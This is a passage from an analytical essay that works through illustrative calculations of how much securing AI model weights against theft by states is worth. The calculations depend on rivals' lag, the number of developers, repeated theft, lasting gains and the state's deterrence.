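The size of this effect depends on the lag, meaning how long the loser would take to catch up without theft. Suppose the lag is six months and the loser steals the weights either on the first day or never. If the chance of theft is 80%, the winner can expect to have the capability to itself for 1.2 months. Cutting the chance to 20% raises this to 4.8 months, a gain of 3.6 months. With a lag of 18 months, the same cut would raise it from 3.6 months to 14.4, a gain of 10.8 months. Security would therefore increase the incentive to race most when it also protects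 the most.

One reply is that companies, not governments, set most of the pace of AI development today. They compete for customers and investors, and a state that steals a model for its weapons scientists takes neither from them, so better security would hardly change how fast they want to go. This reply is weaker if governments come to fund or direct more of the development.

Amodei's case for pacing implies another reply, that a leader needs a secure lead before it can risk slowing down. But the AI Futures Project described how a leader that slows down also slows the rivals that steal from it, and strong security would weaken that effect. Which consideration matters more depends on how much of a rival's progress comes from theft.

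A state that can no longer steal model weights might also turn to sabotage to stop its rival from getting ahead. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong reasons to attempt both theft and sabotage, so they want SL5 to keep models intact and available as well as secret. But weak security does not guarantee restraint, since American and Chinese developers were already racing in 2026, when none of the leading companies could promise to keep a state out.

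## Calculating what a given level of security is worth

A short calculation can show how the value of weight security depends on rivals' lag, the number of leading developers and the kind of harm. Its probabilities are illustrative because there is no public record of state thefts from which to estimate them. No published model appears to value weight security directly, but models of AI races, of decisions to publish weights and of theft each cover part of the problem.

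### One developer and one theft

Suppose that other routes will give a state an equally good model L months after the developer finishes its own, and that a thief needs u months to get a stolen copy into use. The head start is

H = L − u months,

or zero if that is negative. With a lag of six months and one month of preparation, it is five months. If better security lowers the chance of theft from p to q, its value is

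(p − q) × H × h,

where h is the harm the state does in an average month of head start. Lowering the chance from 0.5 to 0.1 prevents 0.4 × 5 = 2 months of head start on average. Until h comes in, the results below are in months of head start prevented.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates the harm from software flaws in the same way, as a loss per unit of time multiplied by how long the flaw stays usable. Defenders can end that harm by fixing the flaw, but nobody can undo the theft of a model, so the state's head start lasts until it would have had an equal model anyway.

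A chance of theft means little unless the period is stated. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines each security level as a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. If a state kept trying and the risk stayed the same in every two-month period, its chance of success would be 12% over five months and 46% over two years. Dean's standard is therefore weaker than an 80 to 90% chance of preventing theft for two years, even though 95% is a higher percentage. The 0.1 in the example is close to the 12% that Dean's standard implies over five months.

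The example also assumes that any theft happens on the first day. If the risk is the same throughout the five months, many thefts come late and gain the thief little, so the same improvement in security prevents 1.1 months of gain instead of 2.

### Which lag to use

Six months is within the measured range. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. These figures are for a leader that keeps improving, and a follower needs longer to catch one that stops improving.

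Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why, using a model of two countries that consider pausing AI development. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by copying from the leader, at speed δ × G. G is the gap in ability, and δ is the share of it that copying closes each month. While the leader keeps moving, the gap stays open and copying stays fast. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and leaves less to copy. The follower then needs

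ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

months to catch up. If copying supplies about 80% of the follower's speed at first, a follower six months behind needs 12 months.

A developer that pauses therefore loses more from a theft. With a lag of 12 months, the head start is 11 months, and the same improvement in security prevents 4.4 months of it instead of 2. Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project and inferred the 80% from them, so none of these figures was measured.

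The advantage depends on the follower being short of chips. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. The advantage also shrinks during a long pause that both countries observe, because their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that broke the pause at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but one that broke it after two years would need only 5.7 months. By then, the improvement in security would prevent a head start of 1.9 months.

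Gan models better protection of algorithms as a slower rate of copying. Halving that rate adds 2.9 months to the time a rival needs to catch up, so if the rival still manages to steal the weights, its head start from the theft is 2.9 months longer.

A single number for the lag doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which models when to publish weights, gives a separate success rate to each route by which a state could gain a capability, including theft, distillation, a foreign release and the state's own development. The rates add up, so the routes still open limit how much closing one delays the state.

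Suppose the other routes take six months on average, and theft alone would have a 50% chance of succeeding within five months. The state then waits 3.3 months on average for the capability. Cutting the chance of theft to 10% raises the wait to 5.3 months, so the added security delays the state by about two months. The delay is 0.4 months if the other routes average two months, and 5.1 months if they average 12. The simple formula gives similar delays of 0.4, 2 and 4.4 months for averages of two, six and 12 months, although the calculation here leaves out the month of preparation.

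Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute for a model. Withholding the model then leaves the state as capable as before and can deprive defenders of a tool. Guarding the weights harms defenders much less, as long as the developer still sells access to the model. The developer could not sell access to a model kept only on the isolated network that the draft SL5 standard describes.

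### Several developers with equivalent models

A state can also try several developers. If its attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that it gets at least one copy is

1 − ∏(1 − p),

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the developers together. With three developers and a 0.5 chance of theft from each, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875. The table shows what happens as they lower their own chances to 0.1, one after another.

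| Developers with strong security | Chance that the state gets a copy | Improvement from the latest developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | – |
| One | 0.775 | 0.100 |
| Two | 0.595 | 0.180 |
| All three | 0.271 | 0.324 |

The third developer achieves more than three times as much as the first for the same effort. If the head start is five months, the first developer alone prevents half a month, and all three together prevent three months.

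Economists call this kind of problem interdependent security. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) traces the idea to Kunreuther and Heal, whose example was an airline that screens its own bags but can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Screening at least protects the airline's passengers from its own bags, whereas the harm from stolen weights falls mostly on people outside the company that lost them. A developer therefore has even less reason than an airline to improve its security before others do.

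Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the benefit of one developer improving its security alone. A method that works against one company may work against all of them, for instance if they buy from the same supplier. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the state has a method that defeats every developer with ordinary security, and otherwise it has none. If only one of the three developers improves, the state's chance of success stays at 0.5, because the method still works against the other two. If all three improve, the chance falls to 0.1. Improving alone also achieves nothing if the state has resources for only one operation and picks the weakest target.

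One developer's security improvement is worth more while only that developer has the capability, because it then lowers the state's chance of stealing the capability by the full 0.4. Suppose one developer is two months ahead of the other two, open-weight models match all three after six months, and any theft from a developer happens as soon as its model is ready. A theft from the leader gives the state a head start of five months, and a later theft from one of the others gives three. The leader's improvement prevents 1.1 months of head start on average, compared with 0.5 if the three are level and 2 if the others are no earlier than the open-weight models. In this example, each month of lead over the other two developers adds 0.3 months to the value of the leader's improvement.

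Merging the companies' efforts would be another way to deal with the weakest target. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* points out that a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) project has less surface to protect. In the formula, replacing three developers with one lowers the chance of theft from 0.875 to 0.5, even if security doesn't improve. But the state could then concentrate on that one project, which might raise the chance again.

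### Theft that happens again

Over two years, a state that steals no models would stay six months behind the leader. If it steals one, it has a better model than it otherwise would for five months. If the developer finishes a new model every six months and the state steals all four, that rises to 20 months. With more frequent releases and unbroken access, the state stays almost level with the leader, and the total rises to 23 of the 24 months.

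If each of four models has a 0.5 chance of being stolen, and each theft gives the state a five-month head start, the state can expect 4 × 0.5 × 5 = 10 months in total. If security lowers the chance to 0.1, the state can expect two months, so security prevents eight months of head start, four times as much as for a single model.

This assumes the state has to break in again for each model. If it keeps its access after the first success, its chance of having each model rises from 0.5 for the first to 0.94 for the fourth, and its expected head start over two years is 15.3 months. Lowering the chance of each new break-in to 0.1 cuts the head start by 10.8 months, to 4.5. Finding and removing the intruder after every theft, without making break-ins any harder, would cut it by 5.3 months.

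In Dean's scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027, the American government finds out within a month, and the theft prompts the company to strengthen its security. The government's effort to raise weight security from SL3 to SL5 takes about 12 months. A known theft would probably change the chances of later thefts in reality too, so multiplying the loss from one theft by four overstates the total if the developer detects the first theft quickly.

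### Gains that outlast the head start

A stolen model that only gives advice or finds software flaws loses its extra value once the state would have had an equal model anyway. But if the model doubles the speed of AI research, the state does ten months of work during the five-month head start and keeps the extra five months of progress afterwards. Google gives a similar reason for stronger security at its research threshold, where it thinks a theft could cause a lasting reduction in society's ability to govern AI.

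That progress puts the state only two and a half months ahead in calendar time, because by then it would have been working at double speed anyway. This is half the advantage it had during the head start. If the theft therefore does half as much harm per month for the other 18 months of a two-year period, its total harm equals that of 5 + 18 × 0.5 = 14 months of head start. Lowering the chance of theft by 0.4 then prevents harm equivalent to 5.6 months of head start.

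The result of 5.6 may be too high, because a follower that is closer to the leader has less left to copy. In Gan's model, copying closes about 11% of the gap to the leader each month, so an extra advantage shrinks at about that rate while the follower is still behind. Applying this rate over the 18 months reduces the result to 3.6. A thief that overtook the leader would lose none of its advantage this way, because it would no longer depend on copying.

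### Which inputs change the answer most

The table changes one assumption at a time from a base case with a single developer, a six-month lag, one month of preparation and one theft whose benefit ends when the head start does. Better security lowers the chance of each theft from 0.5 to 0.1 unless the table gives other figures.

| Change to the example | Months of head start prevented, or the equivalent |
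|---|---|
| No change | 2.0 |
| Lag of 2 months | 0.4 |
| Lag of 12 months | 4.4 |
| Three equal developers, one improves | 0.5 |
| Three equal developers, all improve | 3.0 |
| Stolen model doubles research speed, gains last two years | 5.6 (3.6 if they fade) |
| Four models in two years | 8.0 (10.8 if the thief keeps its access) |
| Three months of preparation | 1.2 |
| Chance of theft falls only from 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.5 |

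The lag changes the value of security by the largest factor. Security is worth 11 times as much when the lag is 12 months as when it is two. Each month of lag matters more when the lag is short, because the thief's preparation takes up a larger share of it. Repeated theft adds the most months. The number of developers matters mainly to a developer that acts alone, because with three equal rivals its security is worth a quarter of what it would be worth without them.

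This ranking depends on the range chosen for each input. A table that varied the lag only between four and eight months, for instance, would show a factor of 2.3 and rank the lag below repeated theft. The ranges also mattered when Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Keeping a model under controlled access was the best policy in 18% of them, but narrower ranges reduced that share to 8% and wider ones raised it to 32%.

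The formula also counts each month of head start as equally harmful, however far ahead the stolen model is. A model that is 11 months better than the alternative is probably more dangerous than one that is one month better. If harm per month rises in proportion to the head start, the value of security rises with the square of the head start. If the result is scaled so that the six-month lag still gives 2 months, a two-month lag gives 0.08 and a 12-month lag gives 9.7. The lag would then matter far more than anything else in the table.

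However, if even a slight lead in AI research decided who stays ahead for good, keeping rivals two months behind could be almost as important as keeping them 12 months behind.

Harm per month is harder to estimate than any of these inputs. Suppose that a head start raises the monthly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. Each month of the head start then causes $1 billion in expected harm, so security that prevents two months is worth $2 billion. If the true figure is one in 1,000, that security is worth $20 billion, and if it is one in 100,000, $200 million. Nobody has good enough evidence to choose among these figures, yet for most plausible costs of state-proof security, whether it is worth buying depends on which figure is right.

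### The combination behind each view

People who think state-proof security buys too little assume a short lag, an advantage that fades and a state that is hard to keep out. If the lag is four months, Epoch AI's average for open-weight models, preparation takes one month, and security lowers the chance of theft from 0.5 to 0.4, then security prevents an expected 0.3 months. This result depends on both the short lag and the small fall in the chance of theft. If security could lower the chance to 0.1, it would prevent 1.2 months even with the same lag.

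People who want to protect even a short lead usually have in mind repeated theft, lasting gains or a pause. With a six-month lag, these cases give between 3.6 and 10.8 months. Some of these people could accept the basic example's figure of 2 months and still favour strong security, because they think each month does a great deal of harm.

The view that strong security is worthwhile only when all leading developers adopt it corresponds to the rows with three equal developers. In those rows, one developer acting alone prevents half a month, while all three together prevent three months. People who hold this view can agree with everyone else about the lag and the harm.

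The highest of these results is 36 times the lowest, although harm per month is the same in all of them. People who agree on how dangerous a stolen model is could therefore reach very different conclusions about how much security is worth.

### What the calculation leaves out

Treating the chance of theft as fixed ignores that a state chooses how hard to try. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* models a defender that commits to its defences first and an attacker that then decides how much effort to spend. To apply this to weights, suppose an operation costs as much as the state would pay for a one-month head start. If the lag is six months and a successful theft gains the state five, a 0.5 chance of success gives an expected gain of 2.5 months, so the state tries. Security that cuts the chance to 0.1 lowers the expected gain to half a month, so the state doesn't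 try, and the full 2.5 months are prevented. If the lag is two months and a successful theft gains only one, the expected gain is half a month even at a 0.5 chance. The state wouldn't try even then, so stronger security wouldn't prevent any further loss.

With a 12-month lag, the state would still try to steal the weights with a 0.1 chance of success, because its expected gain would be 1.1 months. A longer lag can therefore make security more valuable but the state harder to deter. This assumes that the state knows its chances and how soon it will catch up, but it may badly misjudge them.

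The examples leave out the months in which a developer uses a model before releasing it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models companies racing to build AI, includes a delay before rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities. In that model, a longer delay lets the company build a larger lead before rivals respond. If a developer uses a model internally for four months and others match it six months after release, a thief who steals it at the start of internal use gains nine months rather than five. Lowering the chance of theft by 0.4 then reduces the thief's expected gain by 3.6 months.

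The calculation also covers only the weights. A state that cannot get them may put more effort into stealing algorithmic secrets, which would shorten the lag.
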